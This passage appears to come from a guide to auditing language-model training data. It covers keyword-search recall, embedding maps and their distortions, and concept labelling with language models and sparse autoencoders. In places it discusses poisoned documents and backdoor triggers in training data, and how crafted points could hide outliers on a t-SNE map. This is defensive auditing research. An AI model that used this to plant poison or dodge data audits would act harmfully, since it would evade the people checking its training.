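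### Why searchers think they have found more than they have

Reading the hits shows how many of them are bad, but not how many bad pages the query missed. The best-known evidence that people estimate this second number poorly comes from *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), which studied two lawyers defending a large company in a lawsuit. Their legal team could search the case's just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) with an IBM system called STAIRS.

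The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned these into queries, and the lawyers read the results and asked for more searches until they were satisfied. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and they confirmed in writing for each request that they believed they had that many.

Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. They drew random samples from parts of the collection likely to contain more of them, and had the lawyers judge the samples without knowing where they came from. Across the 40 requests they measured, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. Individual searches found between 3% and 79% of the relevant documents. True recall may have been even lower, since the parts of the collection that nobody sampled could also have contained relevant documents.

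High precision helps explain the lawyers' confidence. Four out of five documents they received were relevant, so the searches appeared to be working, and the lawyers couldn't see the relevant documents that the searches had missed. Blair and Maron blamed the low recall on the difficulty of predicting which words other people will use. Recall was little better when a lawyer ran the searches in person. On five requests, the lawyer averaged 15% recall and the paralegal 11%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

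The main challenge came from Gerard Salton, a pioneer of automatic search. Salton (1986), in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, accepted the figures but disputed the conclusion that full-text search works badly and that indexing by hand is better when people need high recall. Blair and Maron had not tested a hand-made index. Salton argued that their result was typical of narrow queries on any system, and compared it with an earlier study of Medlars, a medical database of 700,000 documents that experts had indexed by hand:

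| Type of search | Recall | Precision | Documents returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAIRS average | 20% | 79% | – |
| Medlars, narrow | 19% | 80% | 40–50 |
| Medlars, medium | 58% | 50% | 175 |
| Medlars, broad | 89% | 20% | 500–600 |

Salton's argument about indexing by hand is persuasive, but it does not address the gap between the lawyers' 75% and the measured 20%. Ten years later, in *STAIRS redux* (Blair, 1996), Blair defended the study's method of estimating recall.

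The Medlars figures suggest searching more broadly and reading more, which was reasonable with 700,000 documents but is impractical for a pretraining corpus. The broad searches returned about 0.07% of the collection. The same share of OLMo's pretraining corpus would be 2.2 million documents, or about 18 years of full-time reading at one document a minute.

A study of two lawyers working on one lawsuit is a narrow basis for claims about today's auditors, who have better tools. But the papers on those tools focus on speed and examples, and give little evidence of how much of a corpus's harmful text a person using them would find. The closest evidence is an automated test by Yoneda and colleagues on TREC-COVID, a collection of coronavirus research in which experts have marked the relevant papers. SoftMatcha 2 found 18% of the relevant papers in its first 1,000 results, and BM25 found 15%. These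 figures don't apply directly to auditing, because no person was refining the queries as an auditor would, but they suggest that better matching alone would still miss much of the relevant text.

Even a perfect search engine wouldn't help an auditor find the over-agreeable customer-service replies, which share an attitude but no distinctive words, or a backdoor whose trigger the auditor doesn't know.

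### A procedure for searching

An auditor can do better than the lawyers by treating each search as a small experiment. Suppose the auditor wants to find pages that urge cancer patients to give up chemotherapy for herbal remedies.

The auditor starts with a few seed terms, ideally from several people, including someone who knows the communities involved. An oncology nurse, for example, will have heard phrases from patients that an engineer wouldn't think of. The auditor searches for each term as a phrase and as separate words, with and without capitals if the index is case-sensitive. The auditor then opens a random selection of hits and reads enough of the surrounding text to tell whether the writer is making the claim, reporting it or arguing against it.

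The auditor then does exploratory search, using product names, slogans and nicknames for chemotherapy from the harmful pages as the next queries. Pages that refute harmful claims are useful too, because they often quote them.

A log keeps the auditor honest about what the searches covered. An invented one might begin like this:

| Query | Hits | Read | Harmful | New terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cure cancer naturally" | 41,200 | 50 | 2 | "the protocol" |
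| "chemo is poison" | 310 | 50 | 31 | "cut, burn, poison" |
| "cut, burn, poison" | 1,900 | 50 | 12 | "Dr Harrow's tea" |

The first query probably returned more harmful pages than the second, although the second looks the most successful because most of its results were harmful. In the second query's sample, 31 of 50 pages were harmful, which implies about 190 among its 310 hits. The estimate for the first query is about 1,650, but its sample contained only two harmful pages, so the real number could be anywhere from 200 to 5,600. An auditor without a log might remember the second query as the productive one and drop the first. The log should also record the date, the index version and the type of query, so that someone else can repeat the search.

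Planted texts are a better test of whether a search is complete than waiting until new queries bring up no new pages. The lawyers also stopped when they were satisfied, and an auditor may only have run out of words to try. To run the test, a colleague collects 50 real pages of the kind the auditor is looking for, from outside the corpus, and adds them to a copy of the index but never to the training data. The auditor then searches without having seen them. If the auditor finds and opens 20 of the 50, recall is about 40%, give or take 14 percentage points. If the queries match 45 but the auditor opens only 20, the queries are good and the problem is the amount of reading, which more search terms won't fix.

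The result depends on how the colleague chose the planted pages. If they searched the web for "chemo is poison", the auditor will easily find the pages with the same phrase, and the test will overstate how well the auditor's searches work. It helps to take the pages from complaints, moderators' files or patients' own reports. The auditor can then draw new search terms from the pages they missed, but the next test needs new pages.

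## Drawing a map of the texts and checking what it shows

An auditor who searches by words has to think of the words first. With a map of the texts, the auditor can look for groups that seem odd, then zoom in and read them. This is the main argument for such maps in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 researchers, including an inventor of UMAP, one of the two best-known mapping methods. They report that maps have revealed duplicated samples, wrong labels and clusters of retracted papers that nobody was looking for.

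### From texts to a map

A program first turns each text into an embedding, a list of usually several hundred numbers. It can then compare two embeddings to measure how alike the texts are, usually by cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of lists *a* and *b* is (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of their matching numbers and ‖*a*‖ is the square root of the sum of *a*'s squared numbers. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

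Search by embedding needs only this. The auditor types a sentence or picks a document, and the program ranks all the other texts by their similarity to it. A query about parents who refuse the measles jab can bring up a page that mentions only "unvaccinated kids", which a word search would miss. The matches are looser, though, as the earlier search for "homemade bombs" showed. A claim and its denial also often have similar embeddings, so the auditor still has to read the results.

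A projection method uses the embeddings to give each text a position on a flat map. Another program treats each dense patch of points as a cluster and labels it with words that are common inside it and rare elsewhere. The software also links each point to its text and to details such as its source, date or length, which the auditor can use as filters.

When de Bodt and colleagues mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, the clusters matched recognisable topics such as video games and mathematics. Embeddings mostly reflect subject matter, which limits what an auditor can see. The over-agreeable customer-service replies would probably form clusters for deliveries, refunds and passwords, and the map would not show that they all give in. The poisoned "Tamsin build" tutorials would appear among the other programming tutorials. One way to look for properties other than subject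 is to group texts by named concepts, which the next section covers.

### How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

The older of the two methods, t-SNE, starts by working out how strongly each text *j* counts as a neighbour of text *i*. Writing *x* for a text's embedding, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give this affinity as

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−‖*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*‖² / 2*σᵢ*²) / Σₖ exp(−‖*xₖ* − *xᵢ*‖² / 2*σᵢ*²),

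where the sum runs over every text except *i*. The affinities for each text therefore add up to 1. Suppose there are only two other texts, at distances 1 and 3, and 2*σ*² is 8. The exponentials are exp(−1/8) = 0.88 and exp(−9/8) = 0.32, so the nearer text gets 73% of the affinity and the farther one 27%.

*σᵢ* sets the width of text *i*'s neighbourhood. The user chooses a rough number of neighbours, called the perplexity, and t-SNE adjusts *σᵢ* for each text to match it. *σᵢ* is therefore smaller for texts in crowded regions than for isolated ones. t-SNE then averages *p*(*j*|*i*) and *p*(*i*|*j*) and divides by the number of texts, *n*, which gives *pᵢⱼ* = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / (2*n*).

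For positions *y* on the flat map, the corresponding affinity is

*qᵢⱼ* = (1 + ‖*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖*yₖ* − *yₗ*‖²)⁻¹,

where the sum covers all pairs of different points. From some starting arrangement, t-SNE moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch Σ *pᵢⱼ* log(*pᵢⱼ* / *qᵢⱼ*). Because *pᵢⱼ* multiplies each term, the total rises sharply when close neighbours end up far apart and much less when unrelated texts end up side by side. The steps can also lead to different final maps from different starting arrangements.

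UMAP belongs to the same family as t-SNE. De Bodt and colleagues explain the difference in terms of two forces, one pulling neighbours together and one pushing all points apart. UMAP has a stronger pull, which makes clusters tighter and the gaps between them clearer. Other differences, such as how the two methods weight the links between neighbours, matter little. On the Wikipedia map, UMAP separated the large topics more cleanly, while t-SNE broke them into smaller ones, such as individual countries.

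### Three tools for exploring a map

*WizMap* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) works much like an online street map. From a distance, the user sees contour lines around dense areas, with a few keywords on each. Zooming in brings up finer labels and then individual points. To make the labels, the program divides the map into four squares, then each of those into four, and so on, and picks the words that most distinguish each square from the others. It labelled 1.8 million texts at three levels of detail in about 55 seconds on a laptop.

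The user can also search for a word and see where the matches fall, animate the map by year, or lay one dataset over another. An auditor could lay a new batch of fine-tuning data over the old one and read whatever falls in a previously empty area. The labels help less with small groups, because fifty abusive posts in a square of 5,000 about football will not change the square's keywords.

Embedding Atlas, from Apple, is better suited to filtering. The user drags a file into a web browser, and the tool computes the embeddings, draws a UMAP map, labels the clusters and charts every other column in the file. Selecting a bar in one chart filters the map and all the other charts. The user can also find the nearest neighbours of any point or export a selection. In tests on artificial data, the tool drew up to 4 million points at 60 frames a second and more than 10 million at 25, which is still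 smooth enough to use (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025, *Embedding Atlas*). The tool finds clusters from the density of points on the flat map, so any distortion in the map affects the clusters too.

*Texture* (Epperson, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) shows the texts on most of the screen. Around them are a map and charts of whatever attributes the user supplies, such as dates, topics, sentiment scores or individual words. Selecting a word in a chart filters the list to texts that contain it and highlights the word in each one. Users can also search by embedding, starting from a typed query or an existing text.

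| Tool | Main strength | Largest dataset reported | Tests with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizMap | Labels that change as the user zooms | 3.6 million points | None, only invented scenarios |
| Embedding Atlas | Filtering a large map by other data | Over 10 million artificial points | None |
| Texture | Reading texts next to the charts | 16,000 texts | A study with ten people |

### How much of a corpus fits on one map

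All 1.7 million documents in OLMo's post-training data would fit on one map in WizMap or Embedding Atlas, but a map of 5 million documents from the pretraining corpus would show only 0.16% of its 3.08 billion. If the corpus contained 250 poisoned documents, a random sample of 5 million would include 0.4 of them on average, and would include none two times out of three.

Even a poisoned document that made it onto the map would be hard to see. Ren and colleagues timed Embedding Atlas in a 1,600 by 1,600 pixel window, where five million points would average about two per pixel.

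Drawing more points would not solve this. Wang and colleagues mention another tool, Deepscatter, that can display billions of points, but 3.08 billion documents in the same window would average 1,200 per pixel. Someone would also have to calculate each document's position, but the t-SNE programs that de Bodt and colleagues describe handle only tens of millions of texts. The embeddings alone would take 9.5 terabytes, at 768 numbers per document and four bytes per number.

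Mapping one source at a time is more practical, as with sampling. If all 250 poisoned documents were in one forum, a map of that forum would include them all. They might form a visible cluster if the attacker wrote them from a template, but they would scatter if each was about a different subject.

### What people found with Texture

The ten participants in Epperson and colleagues' study each brought a dataset they had already worked with. The datasets contained between 100 and 16,000 texts and included song lyrics, historical books, research abstracts and chatbot conversations. Two were samples of larger training corpora. All ten participants could program in Python, and most were researchers.

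In the first one-hour session, the ten participants showed the researchers how they normally explored their data. They did most of this in code. Eight read a few examples, often the first rows of the file, and many filtered by keyword. Only one had computed embeddings for their dataset, and nobody used similarity search.

For the second session, the researchers loaded the same data into Texture and added any missing embeddings. After a short demonstration, participants explored the data for 30 minutes. All ten used the map, seven used the button that finds texts similar to a chosen one, and two typed their own similarity searches.

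The most useful discovery for an auditor came from a participant who was preparing prompts for fine-tuning. Some outlying clusters on the map were near-duplicates that began with the same text and differed slightly at the end. They made up around 30% of the dataset. The participant wanted varied training data and hadn't known about the repetition. The participant also said that "AI people hate looking at data" but that Texture made it almost fun.

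Another participant, reading through a sample of 15,000 Reddit posts, noticed one post coming up repeatedly, then saw many small clusters around a large central one on the map. The small clusters were all copies of that post, which made up almost a third of the sample. The map helped the participant find the duplicates, but the projection probably created the gaps between these clusters, since identical texts normally get identical embeddings.

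Participants also rated Texture against their usual methods on a five-point scale. The averages were 4.8 for filtering, 4.6 for finding similar texts and 4.4 for understanding the data. They gave an average of 4.6 to the statement that they had learned something new.

These results measure the participants' satisfaction and what they discovered, but they can't show what share of the faults participants found, because nobody knew how many the datasets contained. The participants had also looked at the data at least once before, and the researchers had done the preparation that often deters people from using embeddings.

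Both of the main discoveries were very common faults. A random sample of ten Reddit posts would have had almost a 90% chance of including the repeated one at least twice, and a short program could have counted the exact copies. But the participants hadn't tried either check in their earlier work, which is a good argument for a tool that makes people want to look at the data.

### Studies that planted something to find

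Some of the same researchers had earlier run a stricter test, using data whose errors they already knew. *Dead or Alive* (Epperson, Gorantla and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that automatically charts each column of a table. Sixteen experienced analysts had 30 minutes to clean and describe 1,942 apartment listings, knowing there were at least ten errors. Analysts whose charts updated automatically found an average of 7.4 of the 16 errors and insights on the researchers' list, and those who had to refresh the charts by hand found 6.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

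The researchers had planted five of the errors themselves:

| Planted error | Analysts who found it |
|---|---|
| Blank default values for the county | 81% |
| City names in a mix of upper and lower case | 69% |
| Negative prices | 69% |
| Floor areas stored as text | 69% |
| Duplicate listings | 38% |

All five faults were visible in the tool, yet ten of the sixteen analysts missed the duplicates. Every analyst had some version of the charts, so the study doesn't show how much the charts helped. The analysts also worked with a table, not with long texts or a map. Spotting bad medical advice takes more knowledge than spotting a negative price, so the success rate for faults in text could well be lower.

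An auditor who looks only for particular faults may miss other obvious ones. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students invented data on the weight and daily steps of 1,786 people, which formed a picture of a gorilla when plotted. Their follow-up, *The data-hypothesis conversation*, reports that students asked only to analyse the data were almost five times as likely to see the gorilla as those who also had three hypotheses to test.

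Critics argue in *The data-hypothesis relationship* that spotting an irrelevant gorilla has little to do with making a scientific discovery. This objection applies less to auditing, because much of an auditor's job is noticing things that don't belong. An auditor with a checklist should probably spend some time looking at the map before turning to the checklist.

### Why gaps and lone points can mislead

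Bergam and colleagues prove that a wide gap on a t-SNE map doesn't show that the texts differ greatly, though people naturally read it that way. Suppose a dataset has two clusters, with texts in the same cluster at distance 1 from each other and texts in different clusters at distance 3. Adding 99 to every squared distance changes the squared distances from 1 and 9 to 100 and 108. The distances are then 10 and 10.39, so the clusters have almost merged.

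In the affinity formula, the added constant multiplies every exponential in the numerator and denominator by exp(−99 / 2*σᵢ*²), and this factor cancels. The two neighbours in the earlier example still have shares of 73% and 27%, and t-SNE's adjustment gives the same *σᵢ* as before. Since t-SNE uses only the affinities, it can draw exactly the same map for both datasets.

Changes in the silhouette score show how much the separation between clusters has changed. For each point, the score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the average distance to the other points in its cluster and *b* is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means clear separation, and a score near 0 means almost none.

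| | Original data | After adding 99 to each squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within a cluster | 1 | 10 |
| Distance between clusters | 3 | 10.39 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| t-SNE map | Same | Same |

Bergam and colleagues show that the real separation between clusters in any clustered dataset can be made as weak as one likes without changing the t-SNE map. When they altered measurements of 2,638 cells in this way, the new t-SNE map was essentially indistinguishable from the original. The clusters moved in the UMAP map but still appeared clearly separate.

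This property of t-SNE is useful because random noise across hundreds of dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, which t-SNE can cancel out. Adding the constant also preserves the order of each text's neighbours. An auditor can still use the map to find groups of related texts, but should not conclude from a wide gap that a group is unusual.

t-SNE maps can also hide how isolated a text is. Each text's affinities add up to 1 however far away the other texts are, so the method treats even the strangest document in a corpus as having neighbours and places it near some of them. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a large dataset, no finished t-SNE map can show a single point separated from the rest by much more than 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 units, if the rest is less than one unit wide). In their experiments, the gap was seldom above 0.2 times the width.

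De Bodt and colleagues then mapped 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. The fraudulent records were outliers in the original data, but t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. Principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method that projects data onto the directions in which it varies most, kept most of the fraudulent records separate. PCA isn't a general replacement for t-SNE, though. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, its two main directions captured only 6.6% of the variation, and the map was a blur with little useful structure.

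The same weakness appeared with text. Bergam and colleagues took 2,225 BBC News articles on five subjects and added 1,100 distant outliers. The five clusters on the t-SNE map looked as good as before, and the outliers did not stand out. Adding just 220 points, placed so that they became near neighbours of many articles, could halve the map's silhouette score. The researchers inserted these points directly as embeddings. An attacker trying to spoil an auditor's map would have to write texts that produced such embeddings, which may be much harder.

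Some distortion is probably unavoidable with any method. For example, a general article on vaccination might be a close neighbour of six specialised articles, no two of which are close neighbours of each other. A flat map has room for only five points that are all within a given distance of a central point and farther than that from one another, so at least one article has to go in the wrong place.

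Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations*, prove a general version of this. For nearly all possible patterns of neighbours among *n* points, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other points farther away grows with the logarithm of *n*, while a screen always has two. This is typically true even when the data has obvious clusters. But the theorem covers patterns drawn at random, and real texts are more orderly, so it doesn't predict how many neighbours will be misplaced on a particular map.

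Arora and colleagues (2018) and Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) proved that t-SNE will show the clusters in the original data if they are compact and sufficiently well separated, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. But clear clusters in a t-SNE picture don't prove that the original data is well separated, since weakly separated data can produce the same picture. The proofs also rely on demanding conditions, and Yang and colleagues (2021) found real datasets with known clusters that t-SNE failed to show properly even after reasonable tuning.

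Experienced researchers also misread these maps. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 papers in biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that misinterpretation was common. A typical error, they write, is to assume that nearby clusters must be similar.

### Checking a map before acting on it

An auditor can use a map to decide where to look, but needs other evidence before deleting anything. In *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), Damrich and Hamprecht worked out what UMAP actually optimises. They warn against taking its maps at face value and advise testing any insight by experiment. For a text corpus, much of this testing means checking the map against the original embeddings and the texts.

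The most direct check is to compare each text's ten nearest neighbours by embedding with its ten nearest on the map. A program counts how many appear in both lists. If the two lists share seven texts on average across a suspicious cluster, the group is probably real. If they share only one, the projection may have placed unrelated texts together.

*LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025), a tool for studying word embeddings, builds this kind of check into the map. It can draw lines from a point to its true nearest neighbours and outline the clusters found in the original space next to those on the map. It also scores each point for false neighbours, which are close only on the map, and for missing ones, which are close only in the original data. To find lone documents, the auditor can skip the map and rank texts by the distance to their tenth-nearest neighbour in the original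 space, which will bring up outliers that t-SNE placed in a cluster.

The auditor should run the projection several times to see which features depend on chance, changing the random starting positions each time and, for a large corpus, also drawing a new sample of documents. A cluster that appears in only two of five runs needs more evidence. A feature that appears in every run can still mislead. The dataset with distances of 1 and 3 and the one with distances of 10 and 10.39 would show the same misleading gap every time, so the auditor has to check the original distances to tell them apart.

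Changing the settings is a separate test, and it matters more for some methods than others. *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* (2026) reports an experiment in which four experts ranked maps of the same data from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), without knowing how each was made. Maps with t-SNE's default settings had an average rank of 2.38, which improved to 1.46 when a language model tuned them. Maps with UMAP's defaults already ranked well, at 1.54, and tuning made their average slightly worse, at 1.88. The experts judged qualities such as how clearly the clusters stood apart, so a higher-ranked map isn't necessarily more faithful to the data. An auditor using t-SNE should try several perplexities and trust the groups that persist across them, regardless of which map looks best.

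It also helps to compare the clusters on the map with clusters calculated from the full embeddings. De Bodt and colleagues advise against running any further analysis on the map's two-dimensional positions, because distortions in the map will then look like features of the data. If an auditor plans to remove a cluster, the list of documents to remove should therefore come from the clusters calculated from the full embeddings.

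The last check is to read some of the texts. Suppose a cluster of 20,000 texts has the label "dosage, tablets, children". The ten texts closest to its average embedding may all be pharmacy leaflets, which would show the auditor what the cluster is mainly about. The ten farthest from the average may include forum posts recommending adult doses for toddlers. Neither group shows how common the bad posts are, so the auditor also needs a random sample from the whole cluster. Even if none of 100 random texts is bad, the cluster could still contain up to about 600 bad ones.

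## Labelling texts by concept so that people know where to look

The embeddings behind a map of texts mostly reflect subject matter. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics, such as health, and separately into 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. They also grouped the same pages into 24 clusters by embedding and compared the clusters with each set of categories using normalized mutual information. This score is 0 if knowing a page's cluster doesn't help in guessing its category, and 1 if the groupings match exactly. It was 0.46 for topic and only 0.13 for format. With 576 clusters, the scores changed by at most 0.03, so using finer clusters doesn't fix the weak match with format.

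Labels can show the tone and stance that such clusters miss. If each customer-service reply were labelled by whether it concedes the customer's point, an auditor could count the labels, notice that nearly every reply concedes, and read the few that don't. Software can produce these labels by prompting a language model or by deriving them from a model's internal activity.

### Asking a language model to name and apply labels

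The simplest method is to write a list of labels and ask a language model which ones fit each text. Wettig and colleagues drafted their categories by hand, used a 405-billion-parameter model to apply them to sample pages, and revised the definitions after reading the results. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because the models' choice between the two was uncertain. Running the large model on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they trained a 140-million-parameter classifier to reproduce its labels.

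A small model trained to imitate a larger model's labelling can label an entire pretraining corpus. Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a half-billion-parameter model that labelled 23.6 billion web documents in about a week on 512 GPUs. At that rate, OLMo's pretraining corpus would take a day or two. The 12 categories cover subject, page type, difficulty and quality, so an auditor could use them to find medical pages with poor technical accuracy, but not pages with a contemptuous tone.

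*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling system called Atlas that covers tone as well as content. A language model first wrote free-form tags for 44 million short passages. For a passage about a Pokémon cartoon, these included "lighthearted" and "fishing-techniques". The researchers then clustered and merged 14 million distinct tags into about 33,600 content labels, and added fixed lists of about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for topics relevant to AI alignment. They trained a smaller model on the results and used it to label 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens. Because each passage is labelled separately, an auditor can more easily find one abusive paragraph on an otherwise polite page.

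The labels are rough. When another language model rated how well they fitted their passages from 1 to 5, the original tags averaged 3.62 and the smaller model's labels 2.94. Madsen and colleagues counted a score of 2 as a success, though it means only that the concept is "at least minimally present". They also have no reliable count of the labels the smaller model missed, because their training data records which labels fit a passage but not which ones don't.

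In a separate study, people saw lists of words typical of a concept and rated possible names for it without knowing where each name came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people averaged 3.50, while names of similar but wrong concepts scored 2.72 or less. Atlas's names are therefore understandable, at least for the 34 concepts compared. But the researchers sampled concepts by subject, so the study is weak evidence about the tone labels.

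An auditor who doesn't know which labels to ask for can have a language model propose them. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which GPT-4o compares each text with five others and suggests five yes-or-no features that set it apart. The method removes near-duplicate features and has GPT-4o check every text for the rest. It then builds a final list by repeatedly adding the feature that most helps a second model predict the texts. On three datasets with known categories, this recovered the categories better than showing GPT-4o 100 texts and asking for 50 features.

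By default, the program discards any feature present in fewer than 5% of texts. That makes sense for summarising a dataset, but it would discard a feature that describes a fault in 1% of them. An auditor can lower the threshold, but lowering it means checking many more features against every text.

### Reading labels from a model's internal activity

The second approach uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE). When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, *x*. An SAE is a small network that converts *x* into a much longer list, *a* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are learned and *f* sets weak values to zero. A second set of learned weights reconstructs *x* from *a*. The SAE is trained to reconstruct *x* accurately with as few non-zero entries in *a* as possible. As a result, many entries, called features, come to respond to something a person can name,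 such as slang or apologies.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, turned this into a way of labelling texts. Their reader model was Llama 3.3 70B, and the company Goodfire had trained the SAE on chatbot conversations. The reader doesn't have to be the model under audit. The method has four steps:

1. Run a text through the reader model and record the value of every feature at every token.
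2. For each feature, keep the highest value it reaches anywhere in the text.
3. Give a language model ten snippets that activate the feature and ten that don't, and ask it for a label that captures the difference. This happens once per feature, not once per text.
4. To count texts, treat each feature as either present or absent.

With invented numbers, the reply "Sorry, you're right, we'll refund it" might give:

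| Feature | "Sorry" | "right" | "refund" | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologies | 6.1 | 0 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Agreeing with someone | 0 | 5.3 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Refunds | 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Croatian text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row of maximums is an embedding whose entries have names, so an auditor can ignore the entries about refunds and sort the replies by agreement. Jiang and colleagues similarly grouped 1,000 solutions to school maths problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or time. When they kept only features related to step-by-step reasoning, the groups reflected how the writers explained their working.

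Search results change in the same way. For a query about a model stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned one that kept repeating "de la peur et".

Taking the maximum means that a single token can be enough to label a whole document. A historian's article that quotes a slur may get the same label as the text it quotes.

### Comparing datasets by feature frequency

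To compare two datasets, a program calculates the share of texts in each that have a given feature, subtracts one share from the other, and ranks the features by the difference. If "agreeing with someone" appears in 96% of a new batch of replies and 61% of the old one, that feature will rank near the top. Jiang and colleagues relabelled the top 200 features, had a language model condense them into at most ten statements, and had another model check each statement against the texts. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) compares preferred with rejected answers in this way to predict what a model will learn from preference data.

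Jiang and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of films from different genres and chatbot answers in different tones, where they knew the true differences. A judge model scored the top five features from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same as the true difference). The SAE averaged 0.75 for genre and 0.80 for tone. When GPT-5 was given the texts and asked for the main difference, it scored 0.90 for genre and 0.78 for tone, so the SAE was not clearly more accurate.

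It did use fewer tokens. Jiang and colleagues compared it with two methods in which a language model lists the differences between pairs of answers and then summarises or clusters them:

| Comparison | SAE | Model lists and summarises | Model lists and clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three chatbots, each against nine others | 3.5 million tokens | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| A fine-tuned model against its original | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
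| Answers with and without a special instruction | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The language model methods used roughly 2 to 8 times as many tokens as the SAE method. The difference was largest with many datasets, because the program can reuse each text's SAE features in every comparison. With only two datasets, the statements from the language model methods covered as many of the distinctive answers as the statements from the SAE method, or slightly more.

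### Finding features that occur together

Some faults are combinations of harmless features. A mention of a religion is unremarkable and so is an insult in a collection of online comments, but a model may learn something ugly if they usually appear together. Jiang and colleagues look for such pairs with normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(*x*, *y*) = ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))] / ln[1 / *p*(*x*, *y*)]

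Here *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are the shares of texts with each feature, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share with both. The score is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they only ever appear together. In a set of 1,000 texts, three invented pairs would score as follows:

| Pair | Texts with first | Texts with second | Texts with both | Expected by chance | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian, emojis | 12 | 20 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
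| Questions, politeness | 400 | 500 | 250 | 200 | 0.16 |
| Two features seen once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

For the first pair, *p*(*x*, *y*) is 0.01 and *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*) is 0.012 × 0.02 = 0.00024. The ratio is 41.7, so the score is ln 41.7 / ln 100 = 0.81. This pair scores high although only ten texts have both features. A program should ignore very rare features because one coincidence can produce a perfect score, as the last row shows.

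Many high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet". Jiang and colleagues therefore kept only pairs whose labels had dissimilar embeddings.

They tested the method by hiding ten artificial texts among 990 from the Pile. The planted combinations were Croatian with emojis, baseball rules with slang, and conservative economic opinions in academic prose. The SAE method recovered all of them. It also did so in a collection of 10,000 texts with between 0.1% and 1% planted. For comparison, the researchers split the larger collection into ten batches and asked a language model for up to ten correlations in each:

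| Planted combination | Batches where the model found it, 0.2% planted | 0.5% planted | 1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Economics and academic style | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The language model was unreliable, and in the smaller test even shuffling the texts changed its answers. The researchers mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, and newer models may do better.

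The SAE test was easier than a real audit because the researchers knew what they had planted. They counted a pair as correct if its labels contained certain keywords, and accepted "Russian" or "Slavic" for Croatian. An auditor would have to notice the odd pair in a list without knowing what to look for.

### The phrase that Tulu 3 learned

Jiang and colleagues also found a pattern that nobody had planted. They took 10,000 of the example prompts and answers that Ai2 used to fine-tune its Tulu 3 model, and looked for features of the prompts that tended to occur with features of the answers. Prompts with maths, lists or mathematical typesetting tended to have answers with a feature for "hope". When the researchers read the examples, they found that many answers to maths problems contained the words "I hope it is correct". A language model asked to find correlations in the same data had missed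 this.

The researchers then compared maths prompts whose answers had the phrase with those whose answers didn't, and listed five features that might trigger it. They wrote new prompts that varied these features and gave them to the trained model. Tulu 3 had learned to produce the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character, as in "Maria buys six apples". Some coding questions with those features also triggered it, although the phrase had come from maths answers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is built on the same base model, never produced it.

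The phrase is harmless, but a dangerous habit could depend on the form of a prompt in the same way. An auditor probably wouldn't search for "I hope it is correct" without a reason, and someone reading examples one at a time might take it for ordinary politeness. The experiment on new prompts was also essential, because the correlation alone couldn't show that the model had learned the habit or which features triggered it.

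### Where SAE labels fail

An SAE can find only what it has features for. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the planted test with a smaller reader model and an SAE of about 16,000 features, they recovered none of the combinations, probably because the SAE often lacked the relevant features. For example, none of its features had "Croatian" or "Slavic" in the label.

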